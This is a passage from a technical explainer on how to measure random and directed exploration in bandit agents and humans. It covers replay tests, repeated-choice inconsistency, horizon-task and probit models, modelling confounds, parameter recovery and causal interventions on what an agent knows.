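For tighter control, the observer can replay a recorded sequence of pulls and payouts to the agent as if the agent had just experienced it, then read the probabilities for the next action without letting the agent act. Estimating a 5% detour rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 sampled runs, while the network's output gives the exact rate in one pass. The output also distinguishes a 51% preference from a 99% preference, which greedy evaluation cannot do.

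*Vintix II* (2026) applies this method to an agent trained across many tasks, holding the current observation fixed and supplying 0, 10, 100 or 500 steps of earlier experience. The action probabilities became steadily more concentrated as the experience grew, which *Vintix II* presents as consistent with drawing from a belief. The result rules out noise of a constant size, but a softmax agent with a fixed temperature would often show the same pattern, because its estimates for the different actions start similar and move apart as data arrive.

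A more precise replay test compares histories that should leave an agent with the same belief. In the two-arm problem, one success and one failure on the unknown arm, in either order, give it an expected payout of 0.5. An agent whose choices depend only on its beliefs should be equally likely to pull that arm after either history. If it pulls the arm 45% of the time after one and 30% after the other, its choices depend partly on the order of the outcomes.

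Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, ran this test on the type of agent Lee and colleagues introduced and on two variants. They took 5,000 histories at a time, sorted each from the lowest payout to the highest, and compared the action probabilities before and after. The probabilities shifted systematically at every history length they tried. In a second test, they replaced each arm's payouts with different numbers that had the same average, and the probabilities shifted again. They then redesigned the network so that its output did not depend on the order of the history. This removed the sorting effect by construction, but replacing the payouts still shifted the probabilities.

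In some of these problems, one variant earned almost exactly what Thompson sampling earns. An agent can therefore match a Thompson sampler's score without choosing the way one would, so a good score is weak evidence about how the agent explores. The failures may be small in practical terms, since a test on 5,000 histories can detect shifts too slight to affect reward. To learn whether a particular detour depends on order, an observer should look at the size of the shift at that history.

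### Giving the agent the same choice twice

Sometimes an observer can see choices but not probabilities, as with people and with many commercial language models. Repeating a situation exactly then gives a measure of randomness. Suppose the agent picks the lower-valued option with probability $p$, independently each time. It gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so it gives different answers with probability

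$$P(\text{inconsistent}) = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

An agent that picks the lower-valued option at random with probability $p = 0.3$ has an inconsistency of 0.42. An agent that also picks it 30% of the time, but always in some situations and never in others, has an inconsistency of 0. Both lose reward equally often, but repeating the same situations distinguishes them.

The formula needs a separate value of $p$ for each situation. Suppose an agent never picks the lower-valued option in half the situations and picks it 60% of the time in the other half. Its average $p$ is 0.3, which would give an expected inconsistency of 0.42, but the correct figure is half of 0.48, or 0.24. An observer who used the average might attribute the difference to a hidden rule, when the agent was only noisier in some situations than in others. In general, variation in $p$ between situations lowers the expected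 inconsistency by twice the variance of $p$.

Applied to the first pull of the two-arm problem, with 40 pulls left, the two methods give the following results.

| Agent | Tries the unknown arm, sampled | Tries it, greedy | Differs on an exact repeat, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Softmax, $\tau = 0.5$ | 45% | 0% | 49.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | 0% | 48% |
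| Near-tie, 51% for the unknown arm | 51% | 100% | 50% |
| Directed exploration | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed mistake in favor of the unknown arm | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Repeated runs reveal the near-tie between actions that greedy evaluation hid. They cannot distinguish directed exploration from a fixed mistake, because neither is random. To tell those two apart, an observer must change what the agent knows or how many pulls remain.

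### How much of human exploration is random

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, used repeated choices to examine a long-standing finding that people choose more variably when new information would be more useful. Participants played short games with two slot machines, making four prescribed pulls and then one or six free choices. Unknown to the players, each game appeared twice, several minutes apart, with the same prescribed pulls and the same payouts. The study included the 65 of 80 students who played well enough, and they completed an average of 65 repeated pairs.

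On the first free choice, people were inconsistent more often than a fixed rule would allow but less often than independent random draws would predict, at both the short and the long horizon. Wang and Wilson calculated the prediction for random draws separately for each combination of payout difference and available information, which guards against the averaging error described above.

To put a size on the two parts, they fitted a model in which a person chooses the right-hand machine when

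$$\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b + n_{\text{det}} + n_{\text{ran}} > 0$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the difference in average observed payout, $A\,\Delta I$ is a bonus for the machine the person knows less about, and $b$ is a preference for one side. The noise term $n_{\text{det}}$ takes the same value both times a game appears, so it captures any reaction to the particular payouts that the rest of the model misses. The other noise term, $n_{\text{ran}}$, is redrawn each time.

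The repeatable part accounted for about 14% of the variance in the noise, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 28.8%. The other 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because $n_{\text{ran}}$ also includes the effects of anything that changed between the two showings, such as where the person was looking, whether they were fidgeting, or what they remembered of earlier games. The method also tends to understate the repeatable part. When Wang and Wilson simulated players with known noise levels, it recovered nearly all of the random noise's standard deviation but only about 68% of the repeatable noise's.

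Both kinds of noise grew by about the same ratio at the longer horizon. Wang and Wilson point out that a weaker response to reward would have this effect. If a person gives $\Delta R$ only half its usual weight, dividing the expression by one half restores the weight and doubles both noise terms, without changing the choices. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) had shown that choices alone cannot distinguish a weaker reward signal from stronger noise or from a willingness to decide on less evidence. Response times can distinguish the last of these, and in their data most of the change came from the ratio of signal to noise. So the apparent increase in randomness at the long horizon could come from people attending less to a payout difference they can correct for later.

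Luo and colleagues approached the question through prediction. If the extra variability at the long horizon came from rules that simple models miss, then more flexible models should find those rules and predict long-horizon choices almost as well as short-horizon ones. On their pooled data from the same kind of game, they trained seven kinds of neural network, from a recurrent network with two units to transformers. The networks fitted the choices clearly better than the standard model did, but a gap in accuracy remained in every analysis:

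| What the networks could use | Short horizon | Long horizon | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current game only | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Current game and who was playing | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Each person's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Current game and memory of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

The third analysis tests whether the gap developed with practice, and the last covers the influence of earlier games, which repeated games do not control for. The networks that were given each player's identity left a gap of 6.0 points, almost the same as the 6.1 points left by the standard model when Luo and colleagues fitted it to each person. Within long games, choices became easier to predict as fewer remained, which is consistent with choices varying more when information is more useful. The paper's title, *Random Exploration is Random*, makes a stronger claim than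 its discussion. According to the discussion, the gap does not prove irreducible randomness, because a network cannot learn from influences that nobody recorded, such as a glance or a passing mood.

### What carries over to artificial agents

An experimenter can repeat a situation far more exactly for an artificial agent than for a person. Resetting the memory removes the influence of earlier games, replay reproduces the history identically, and there are no unmeasured effects of gaze or boredom. If the experimenter can read the agent's probabilities, the repeated-choice method adds little, because $p$ is already known. The method is most useful for agents that outsiders can only query, and for checking that the output probabilities include all of the agent's noise. If the network gives an action a 30% probability but exact repeats always produce the same choice, the runs probably share a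 seed or greedy selection is switched on.

Prediction also works better on artificial agents, because the limit on accuracy is known. If an agent picks the unknown arm 30% of the time after a given history, no model given only that history can predict its choice more than 70% of the time. A predictor that is right only 60% of the time therefore fails to capture some rule in the agent's choices, and it can be improved until it reaches 70%. Nobody knows this limit for a person, which is why better models have not settled the question about people.

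The results from 65 students don't imply that 86% of a trained network's variability is random, or that its variability will grow when more choices remain. "Random" also means something different for an agent. Anyone who has the seed can predict a program's random numbers exactly, so the useful question is whether a choice depended on the agent's history or on the random draw.

### Noise that lasts a whole episode

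All of these methods can fail when the noise persists, as it does in the robots of Gupta and colleagues, which draw one random vector $z$ per episode:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t, z)$$

Greedy evaluation stops sampling each action $a_t$ but still samples $z$, so the robot heads for different spots in different episodes.

If 30% of the possible vectors send the robot to a far corner, two episodes with separate draws will differ in whether it goes there 42% of the time, as the formula predicts. But an observer who repeats the situation with the same $z$ will see no difference and may mistake the trip for a settled plan. Each repeat therefore needs a fresh draw of every random input, including any that the agent receives only once.

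Gupta and colleagues tested the role of the vector by holding it constant. A simulated four-legged robot then covered a much narrower range of ground than when it drew a new vector each time. Randomness in individual steps still caused some variation, but the vector accounted for most of the range.

This noise is also useful, because training shaped it. In one family of tasks, the robot has to push a block to a target without knowing which of several blocks is the right one, so a good strategy is to try a different block in each episode. The learned vectors make the robot vary which block it tries and steer it away from motions that touch nothing. But the vector does not depend on what the robot has found out in the new task. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stayed frozen, the robot would keep trying the wrong blocks as often as before, even after it had pushed the right one to the target. Gupta and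 colleagues narrow the range of vectors by further training, adjusting $\mu$ and $\sigma$ after the robot has collected some reward.

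## Measuring a pull toward uncertainty in choice data

Repeating a situation shows how random an agent's choices are, but not whether they favor options the agent knows little about. Counting how often it picks the less familiar option does not answer this question, because an agent that prefers good options becomes more familiar with them.

Suppose an agent plays two slot machines once each and gets 60 points from one and 40 from the other. It then plays the better one seven more times and keeps getting about 60. If each machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 8 points, the agent's estimate of the average payout now has a standard error of about 3 points for the first machine and about 8 for the second. The machine that looks worse is also the more uncertain one, so whenever the agent passes up the better-looking machine, it picks the more uncertain one, even if it is epsilon-greedy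 and ignores uncertainty.

Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, argue that this confound made earlier brain research hard to interpret. Some studies counted a choice as exploratory when a person picked the less-known option, and others when they picked the lower-valued one. Over many trials, the two definitions cover mostly the same choices, so neither kind of study could show whether a brain region was involved in seeking information or in choosing at random.

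### Fixing the evidence before the first free choice

The *horizon task*, which Wang and Wilson used, breaks the link between value and familiarity by prescribing the player's first few choices. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, had people choose between two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payouts varied around a fixed average, and these averages differed by 4 to 30 points. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of every game. In unequal games, written [1 3], the player saw one payout from one machine and three from the other, and in equal games, written [2 2], two from each. The player knew from the start whether they would then get one free choice or six.

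Because the experimenters set the number of plays without regard to the payouts, the better machine was no more likely than the other to be the familiar one, but only at the first free choice. When Zajkowski and colleagues ran the task, the correlation between which machine had the higher average and which one the player had played more often was about zero at that choice and soon turned positive as players moved to the better machine. They therefore based most of their analysis on the first free choice and made little use of the other five in a long game.

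Games with one free choice provide a baseline. The player cannot use anything that choice reveals, so a player who picks the less-known machine does so for some other reason, such as a liking for the unfamiliar. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore measures exploration as the change from one-choice games to six-choice games, which controls for each person's general variability and attitude to ambiguity.

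Two simple measures need no fitted model. In unequal games, the observer counts how often the first free choice goes to the machine the player has seen only once. If this share rises when six choices remain, the player is seeking information. In equal games, the observer counts how often that choice goes to the machine with the lower average so far. The player knows as much about one machine as the other, so picking the lower one brings no extra information. A rise in this share therefore means choices have become more variable.

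Both measures also pick up irrelevant habits, such as a preference for the machine on the left, so researchers usually fit a model as well:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + B)/\sigma\big)}$$

As in Wang and Wilson's model, $\Delta R$ is the difference in average payout so far (here left minus right), $A$ is the *information bonus* and $B$ is the side bias. $\Delta I$ is +1 if the player knows less about the left machine, −1 if the player knows less about the right one, and 0 in equal games. A single term $\sigma$, the *decision noise*, covers the variability the rest of the model does not explain. Without a side bias, the player is indifferent when the less-known machine's average payout so far is $A$ points lower than the other's.

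If $A$ is 8 and $\sigma$ is 4, the player picks a less-known machine 73% of the time when it looks 4 points worse. Without the bonus, the figure would be 27%. Doubling the noise moves both figures toward 50%, to 62% and 38%.

Wilson and colleagues fitted this kind of model to 30 students, each of whom played 320 games. With six choices left, the students picked the less-known machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. The information bonus was larger in six-choice games than in one-choice games for 25 of the 30 students, and decision noise was larger for 28. The students' bonus was larger than an optimal player's, and an optimal player would have shown no decision noise.

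The bonus and the noise can also change separately. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. The information bonus in six-choice games fell by about 4.8 points, while decision noise stayed about the same.

An experimenter can run the same test on a trained agent by replaying four recorded pulls into its memory and reading its action probabilities. But the agent might never produce such a history on its own. If it has learned to try every arm before repeating any, three straight pulls of one arm are outside its experience, and its reaction to them may reveal little about how it normally explores.

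### How a bonus and sampling change the choice curve

The horizon task records only whether a machine is more, less or equally familiar. Samuel Gershman's *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018) instead calculates how uncertain an ideal learner would be at each choice. The learner's belief about option $k$ is a normal distribution with mean $Q(k)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(k)$. The value difference $V$, the relative uncertainty $\mathrm{RU}$ and the total uncertainty $\mathrm{TU}$ then describe a choice between two options.

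$$V = Q(1)-Q(2), \qquad \mathrm{RU} = \sigma(1)-\sigma(2), \qquad \mathrm{TU} = \sqrt{\sigma(1)^2+\sigma(2)^2}$$

Take an agent that adds a bonus of $w$ times its uncertainty to each option's value. Its choices also contain noise $\varepsilon$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It picks option 1 when $V + w\,\mathrm{RU} + \varepsilon$ is above zero, which happens with probability

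$$P(1) = \Phi(V + w\,\mathrm{RU})$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Plotted against $V$, this is an S-shaped curve. It crosses one-half at $V = -w\,\mathrm{RU}$ instead of at zero, so the bonus slides the whole curve sideways and leaves its steepness unchanged.

A Thompson sampling agent has neither a bonus nor separate noise, since all its variability comes from the draws it makes from its belief. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean $V$ and variance $\sigma(1)^2+\sigma(2)^2$, so option 1 wins with probability

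$$P(1) = \Phi(V/\mathrm{TU})$$

This curve crosses one-half at $V = 0$ whichever option is more uncertain. Its slope there is about $0.4/\mathrm{TU}$, so the curve flattens as $\mathrm{TU}$ grows.

The table applies both formulas to an option that looks one point worse ($V = -1$). The bonus has a weight of 1, and the "noise only" agent has the same noise as the bonus agent but no bonus.

| Uncertainty about the worse-looking option | Uncertainty about the other | Noise only | Thompson sampling | Bonus and noise |
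|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| 3 | 3 | 16% | 41% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 38% | 84% |
| 1 | 3 | 16% | 38% | 0.1% |

Raising both uncertainties from 1 to 3 changes only the Thompson sampler's choices, while swapping uncertainties of 3 and 1 between the options changes only the bonus agent's choices. An experiment can therefore separate the two rules by changing total and relative uncertainty independently.

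Gershman's model combines them:

$$P(1) = \Phi\big(w_1 V + w_2\,\mathrm{RU} + w_3\,V/\mathrm{TU}\big)$$

This is a *probit* regression, which passes a weighted sum through $\Phi$ to get a probability. The weight $w_1$ measures sensitivity to value, $w_2$ measures the pull toward uncertainty, and $w_3$ measures randomness that grows with total uncertainty. A pure Thompson sampler has $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$.

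Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, tested these predictions on 116 people, who each played 30 games of ten choices. A label marked each machine as safe or risky. A safe machine paid the same amount throughout the game, while a risky machine's payouts varied around a fixed average. With one machine of each kind, a player who has tried both is more uncertain about the risky one. With two risky machines, the labels don't make either one more uncertain than the other, but total uncertainty is higher than with two safe machines.

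Both predictions held. Swapping which machine was risky moved the crossing point without a significant change in steepness. Replacing two safe machines with two risky ones flattened the curve without a significant change in the crossing point. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras add that the curve could also flatten because people learn less well from two risky machines. They therefore also compared models choice by choice, using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The score was 13,493 for value alone, 12,874 with relative uncertainty added, and 12,689 with $V/\mathrm{TU}$ added as well.

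The Thompson sampling term alone did far worse, at 17,262. A likely reason is that someone who has tried each of two safe machines once knows exactly what both pay. A Thompson sampler would never pick the worse one again, but people sometimes do.

Tomov and colleagues ran the task with 31 people and estimated $w_1$ at 0.166, $w_2$ at 0.175 and $w_3$ at 0.005. The ratio of $w_2$ to $w_1$ is about 1, so people chose as if each extra point of standard deviation in their belief was worth about one point of reward. The small $w_3$ is not comparable with the other two weights, because $V/\mathrm{TU}$ has no units and becomes very large when a player already knows two safe machines. The sideways shift was clear in this smaller group, but the evidence for flattening was weak (p = 0.07).

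The positive $w_2$ in Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras's experiment shows a pull toward uncertainty. Every game had ten choices, so the result doesn't show that the pull depends on how useful the information would be. The horizon task tests this by comparing short and long games.

### When the worse-looking option wins more than half the time

In the table, only the bonus agent picks the worse-looking option more than half the time. Noise that is equally likely to favor either of two options cannot produce this result. When $V$ is negative, the agent picks option 1 only if the noise favors it by more than $|V|$, which happens at most half the time. This limit holds for epsilon-greedy, softmax, Thompson sampling and any mixture of them. With a bonus, the agent picks the worse-looking option more than half the time whenever $w\,\mathrm{RU}$ is larger than the shortfall in value.

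Detecting a strong bonus this way takes little data. If an agent picks the worse-looking option in 17 of 20 independent repeats, the probability that an agent choosing each option half the time would pick it at least that often is about 0.1%. A weak preference takes more data to detect, since a rate of 55% needs about 400 repeats to be two standard errors above 50%.

An agent with an uncertainty bonus can still pick the worse-looking option less than half the time. If that option has an uncertainty of 3, the other has 1, and the bonus weight is 0.25, the agent picks it 31% of the time, which a Thompson sampler might also do. Swapping the uncertainties distinguishes the two agents, because the bonus agent's rate falls to 7% while the Thompson sampler's does not change.

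With three or more options, a Thompson sampler still picks any given worse-looking option at most half the time, because that option's draw has to beat the best-looking option's draw. But it can pick the option with the lowest expected reward more often than any other, so being the most frequent choice is not evidence of an uncertainty bonus. An agent without a bonus can also pick a worse-looking option more than half the time because of a side bias or a fixed mistake. Swapping the options' positions removes the effect of a side bias but not of a fixed mistake.

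The argument also requires $V$ to be the agent's own estimate. An agent that starts out optimistic may think the unfamiliar option is better. Zajkowski and colleagues had this problem because their players had to remember the payouts, and the fitted learning rule left part of each player's starting guess in every estimate.

Suppose the first play of a machine replaces 70% of the starting guess, the second replaces 50% of the current estimate, and the third replaces 40%. The estimate then retains 30% of the starting guess after one play and 9% after three. Raising the starting guess by 10 points therefore adds 3 points to the estimate for a machine the player has seen once and 0.9 points to the estimate for one seen three times. The player's first free choices will look the same as if the player had an extra information bonus of 2.1 points.

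Zajkowski and colleagues suggest adding more forced plays to make the starting guess matter little. They also compared the bonus in short and long games, for which their model gives a player the same starting guess. The effect of the magnetic pulses on the change in bonus between short and long games was not correlated with their effect on the guess.

### Mistakes about what the agent believes

The model of learning supplies $V$, $\mathrm{RU}$ and $\mathrm{TU}$, so an error in it affects every weight. *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* (Guo and Yu, 2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 21 people chose among three machines. Each game began with six forced plays. In unequal games, the player saw one machine four times, another twice and the third not at all. The machines' average payoffs stayed the same throughout a game, and the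 experimenters had told the players this.

Guo and Yu compared three accounts of how people learned: an ideal learner that assumes the averages are fixed, a simple rule that moves the estimate part of the way toward each new payout, and a learner that behaves as if the averages drift over time. The third fitted best, beating the simple rule for 20 of the 21 people even though both included a bonus.

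Fitting the drifting learner also gave a much larger bonus, 4.05 points for each point of standard deviation. Typical standard deviations were 10 to 20 points, so the bonus came to 40 to 80 points, about as much as the payouts themselves. By this account, uncertainty drove more than half of the first free choices in unequal games. With the wrong learning model, the calculated uncertainty doesn't match what people were uncertain about. Choices driven by uncertainty then look erratic, and the fit gives a smaller bonus and more noise.

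The 4.05 overstates how many points people would give up to try an unseen machine, because part of this large bonus compensates for a decay in the same model. On every turn, the estimate for an unplayed machine moves 6% of the remaining distance toward −82 points. At these average settings, an estimate that starts at 40 points falls to about 2 after six forced plays that leave the machine out.

The right learning model for a trained agent depends on its training. If payouts drifted in the problems it trained on, it should become uncertain again about an arm it has not pulled for a while. An observer who assumes fixed payouts will mistake its returns to that arm for noise. To avoid this, the observer can fit several learning models and compare how well each predicts held-out choices. Guo and Yu's results suggest that first free choices are less sensitive to the learning model than later ones.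 When they fitted the simple rule to first free choices alone, it predicted them about as well as the drifting learner did.

### Habits and permanently noisy options

An agent that tends to repeat its last choice will keep returning to the option it knows best, so it can appear to avoid uncertainty even when it is indifferent to it. Suppose two options look equally good to such an agent, its uncertainty is 1 about the option it has just chosen and 3 about the other, and habit adds 1 to the score of the option it has just chosen. With a noise of 1, the agent picks the more uncertain option 16% of the time. A model with no term for habit can reproduce that figure only with an uncertainty weight of −0.5, although the agent's true weight is 0.

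The opposite error can also occur. An agent that switches after any disappointing payout will look as if it seeks uncertainty. The option it has just played is usually the more familiar one, so it will often switch to the less familiar one.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe a standard way to model repetition. The observer keeps a running tally $C_k$ of how often the agent has recently picked option $k$ and updates it after every choice:

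$$C_k \leftarrow C_k + \alpha_c\,(a_k - C_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if the agent picked option $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_c$ sets how quickly the influence of old choices fades. The model adds a multiple of $C_k$ to the score of option $k$, which gives habit its own weight. In the horizon task, the experimenter can also balance which machine comes last in the forced plays, so that repeating the last play does not always mean picking the familiar machine.

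Playing a machine reduces uncertainty about its average payout but not the variability of its payouts. In Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras's task, an ideal learner's uncertainty about a risky machine's average payout has a standard deviation of 10 points at the start, 3.7 after one play and 1.3 after nine, while individual payouts keep varying with a standard deviation of 4. A person who likes gambling for its own sake would choose the risky machine early in the game, just as a person seeking information would. The safe and risky labels do not separate these motives, because once a player has tried both machines, the one with variable payouts is always the more uncertain. Tomov and colleagues note that directed exploration is closely related to risk-seeking.

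An experimenter can separate a bonus for uncertainty from a preference for variable payouts by adding a term for payout variability to the model and by running longer games. After 200 plays, the player knows a risky machine's average to within 0.3 points, so the uncertainty bonus has almost vanished, but the preference for variable payouts hasn't changed. The horizon task avoids much of the problem by giving both machines the same payout spread, so they differ only in how much the player has seen of each.

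### Mixed groups and leftover influences

Averaging across agents can hide a strong pull toward uncertainty. Suppose half of a group of agents have an uncertainty weight of 0.5 and the other half have −0.5. When two options look equally good and their uncertainties are 3 and 1, the first half pick the more uncertain option 84% of the time and the second half pick it 16% of the time. The group average is 50%, the same as if every agent had a weight of zero.

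Individual fits do show such differences. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, fitted the probit model separately to each of the 44 people in Gershman's 2018 data. They found three groups, including many people who resembled Thompson samplers and others who used a mixture of strategies. Agents trained from different random seeds can also differ, so an observer should fit each one before averaging.

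Two of Guo and Yu's 21 participants had negative bonus weights, meaning that they avoided uncertainty according to the fitted model. Yet they picked the never-seen machine on 50% and 44% of their first free choices in unequal games, which is below the other participants' average of 68% but above the one in three expected from picking at random among three machines. The negative weights conflict with this simple count, and they are valid only if the model's other assumptions hold.

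One person may also seek uncertainty in some situations and avoid it in others. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* starts from the hypothesis that people avoid uncertainty when it is hard to choose what to explore, since memory and time are limited. It examines how exploratory choices change with a person's overall uncertainty and with forgetting. A single weight per person would average over these changes, so the observer should check whether the weight differs between choices with high and low total uncertainty.

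The noise term includes any influence on choice that the model leaves out. The probit model fixes the standard deviation of the noise at 1 and expresses every weight relative to it. If the model omits an influence that is unrelated to $V$ and $\mathrm{RU}$ and has a standard deviation of 1, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, and each fitted weight shrinks to 71% of its true size. A lower $w_2$ in one group of agents could therefore mean a weaker pull toward uncertainty or just more influences missing from the model.

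Dividing $w_2$ by $w_1$ corrects for this in a model without the $V/\mathrm{TU}$ term, since both weights shrink by the same factor. The ratio gives the bonus in points of reward, as $A$ does in the horizon task. Dividing does not help when the omitted influence is related to uncertainty, as habit is, because that distorts $w_2$ itself. A large noise term also does not show that the agent chose at random, so Wang and Wilson repeated identical games to measure how much of the noise recurred.

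### Checking the method on agents with known rules

A fit can return plausible parameter values that are badly wrong. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating choices from the model before fitting it to real data, and then checking *parameter recovery*. The observer picks parameter values, simulates an agent with those values on the same task for the same number of trials, fits the model to the simulated choices and compares the fitted values with the true ones. If they match poorly, either the code has a bug or the experiment is too small or too badly designed to measure those parameters.

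In one example, a simulated player makes 1,000 choices between two machines that pay off 20% and 80% of the time. The player learns with a simple rule and chooses by softmax with inverse temperature $\beta$. Across 1,000 simulated players, the fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones when $\beta$ was between 1 and 10. Outside this range, the agreement was worse and the learning rate was also harder to recover. At very high values of $\beta$, the player almost always picks the better-looking machine, so raising $\beta$ further barely changes the choices.

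Trained agents are often close to greedy, so their choice curve is almost a step, and the bonus determines where the step falls. If every test history makes the uncertain option look 10 points worse and the agent's bonus is 3 points, the agent will never pick that option, and bonuses of 0, 3 and 5 will fit the data equally well. To locate the step, the experimenter needs histories with value differences on both sides of it.

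Recovery also reveals trade-offs between fitted parameters. If the observer draws the true bonus and the true starting guess independently but their fitted values are correlated, the fit is substituting one for the other, as happened in Zajkowski and colleagues' task. Wilson and Collins advise redesigning the experiment or rewriting the model where possible, and otherwise reporting the trade-off. They also advise starting the fitting routine from many different points, because it can stop at values that fit better than nearby ones but aren't the best overall.

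Wilson and Collins stress that parameter recovery is a best-case test, because the simulated agent follows the same model that the observer fits. Guo and Yu simulated their drifting learner and recovered its parameters well. The true and fitted values of the decay rate, decay target, drift and bonus correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Their experiment can therefore measure these quantities in people who learn that way, but the correlations are not evidence that people do.

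A stricter check before trusting a positive $w_2$ is to fit the model to simulated agents that have no bonus: a noise-only agent, a Thompson sampler, an agent with a habit and an agent with an optimistic starting guess. If the fit often returns a bonus for any of them, the model needs another term or the task needs more forced plays.

The fitted model should also reproduce the behavior it is meant to explain. Guo and Yu simulated their models with the parameters fitted to people and counted how often the first free choice went to the never-seen machine and how often to the one with the highest average. The drifting learner matched people's choices closely. The simple rule did so only when it was fitted to first free choices alone, not when it was fitted to every free choice. In Wilson and Collins's experience, modeling is rarely informative when simple measures show no trace of the effect.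 If the share of choices that go to the less-known machine does not rise between one-choice and six-choice games, a fitted bonus that does rise is more likely due to a problem in the model than to exploration.

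## Changing what the agent knows and watching the detour

A positive weight on uncertainty in a fitted model shows that an agent favors options it knows little about. But those options may also be new, be in a particular place or have some feature that training happened to reward, and any of these could cause the choice. To test whether uncertainty is the cause, an experimenter can change what the agent knows, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent still takes the detour.

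In the running example, with the known arm at 0.6 and 40 pulls left, an agent that maximises total reward tries the unknown arm first. Now suppose a display tells the agent at the start that the unknown arm's rate is 0.5. The agent should expect the same immediate reward from that arm as before, so pulling it still gives up 0.1, but the agent has nothing left to learn from it. A directed agent now never pulls it. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ still pulls it 5% of the time. A softmax agent that looks only at immediate reward, with $\tau = 0.1$, still pulls it 27% of the time:

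$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.6-0.5)/0.1}} = 0.27$$

### Estimating the effect of missing knowledge

The quantity to estimate is the difference between two probabilities, where $F$ is the fact that the probe would reveal:

$$\Delta = P(\text{probe} \mid do(F\ \text{unknown})) - P(\text{probe} \mid do(F\ \text{supplied}))$$

The $do$ notation, from causal inference, means that the experimenter imposes the condition instead of selecting runs in which it happened to hold. Selecting runs would bring back the confound between familiar arms and good ones.

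Showing the agent 0.5 works because that is the reward it should already expect from the unknown arm. If the display showed 0.2, the softmax agent's rate would fall from 27% to 2%. That drop might look like satisfied curiosity, but the agent would only be responding to a lower estimate.

Showing the agent each arm's true rate does not solve the problem. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many bandit problems, a Thompson sampling agent that knows the rate pulls the arm in the 40% of problems where the rate is above 0.6. It also pulls the arm 40% of the time when the rate is unknown, so $\Delta$ would be zero even though its choices depend on its uncertainty. The epsilon-greedy agent would pull the arm 5% of the time when it doesn't know the rate and 41% when it does, so $\Delta$ would be −36 points even though that agent ignores uncertainty.

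The agent's estimate may also differ from 0.5. If training has led it to expect 0.7 from any new arm, showing it a value of 0.5 will stop its detours for a reason unrelated to learning. Such an agent would also pull the unknown arm when only one pull remains, but a directed agent would not.

To measure $\Delta$ precisely, the experimenter runs episodes in pairs that share the same seeds and differ only in whether the display shows the rate. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which the agent probes only when the fact is unknown, and $c$ the share in which it probes only when the fact is supplied. With $n$ pairs, the estimate and its approximate 95% interval are

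$$(b - c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose an agent probes in 60% of episodes when the rate is unknown and 20% when the display shows it. Across 200 pairs of episodes with shared seeds, it probes only when the rate is unknown in 42% of pairs ($b$) and only when the rate is displayed in 2% ($c$). Then $\Delta$ is 40 points, with an interval from 33 to 47. Using separate seeds would widen the interval to 31 to 49.

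Pairing runs helps most when the information has no effect. An epsilon-greedy agent with shared seeds makes the same accidental detours in both runs, so no pair differs. The formula then gives an interval of zero width, which is too narrow, but 300 pairs without a difference still imply that fewer than about 1% of pairs would differ. With separate seeds and 300 runs per condition, the uncertainty would be about ±3.5 percentage points.

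### Why observation is not enough

An agent can appear to respond to one thing while responding to another that usually accompanies it. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to collect a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In agent A's training, each floor type (grass or sand) always appeared with the pill on the same side, while agent B trained on every combination. In mazes that kept agent A's pairing and had the pill on the left, each agent went left with probability 0.996, so both seemed to be following the pill.

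Déletang and colleagues then moved the pill without changing the floor. Agent B still found it with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance. When they changed the floor instead, agent A's choice of side followed the floor about 99% of the time, while agent B ignored it. They calculated the 0.536 by taking agent A's probability of going left on each floor when the pill was on the left, then averaging the two, weighted by how often each floor occurred overall. In the matched mazes, a pill on the left always came with the same floor, but the average counts both floors about equally, and an agent that follows the floor goes left on only one of them. Similarly, if the unknown arm was always red during training, an agent that learned to pick red would look like one that seeks information.

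Another of their experiments has the same structure as $\Delta$. A reward lies behind a door, and the agent needs a key only if the door is closed. An agent trained with both open and closed doors picked up the key in 99.8% of runs with the door closed and 51.3% with it open. An agent trained only with closed doors picked it up in 99.8% of runs with the door closed and 99.6% with it open. Closing the door therefore raised the rate of key pickup by 48.5 percentage points for the first agent and 0.2 for the second, although both collected the reward in more than 97% of runs.

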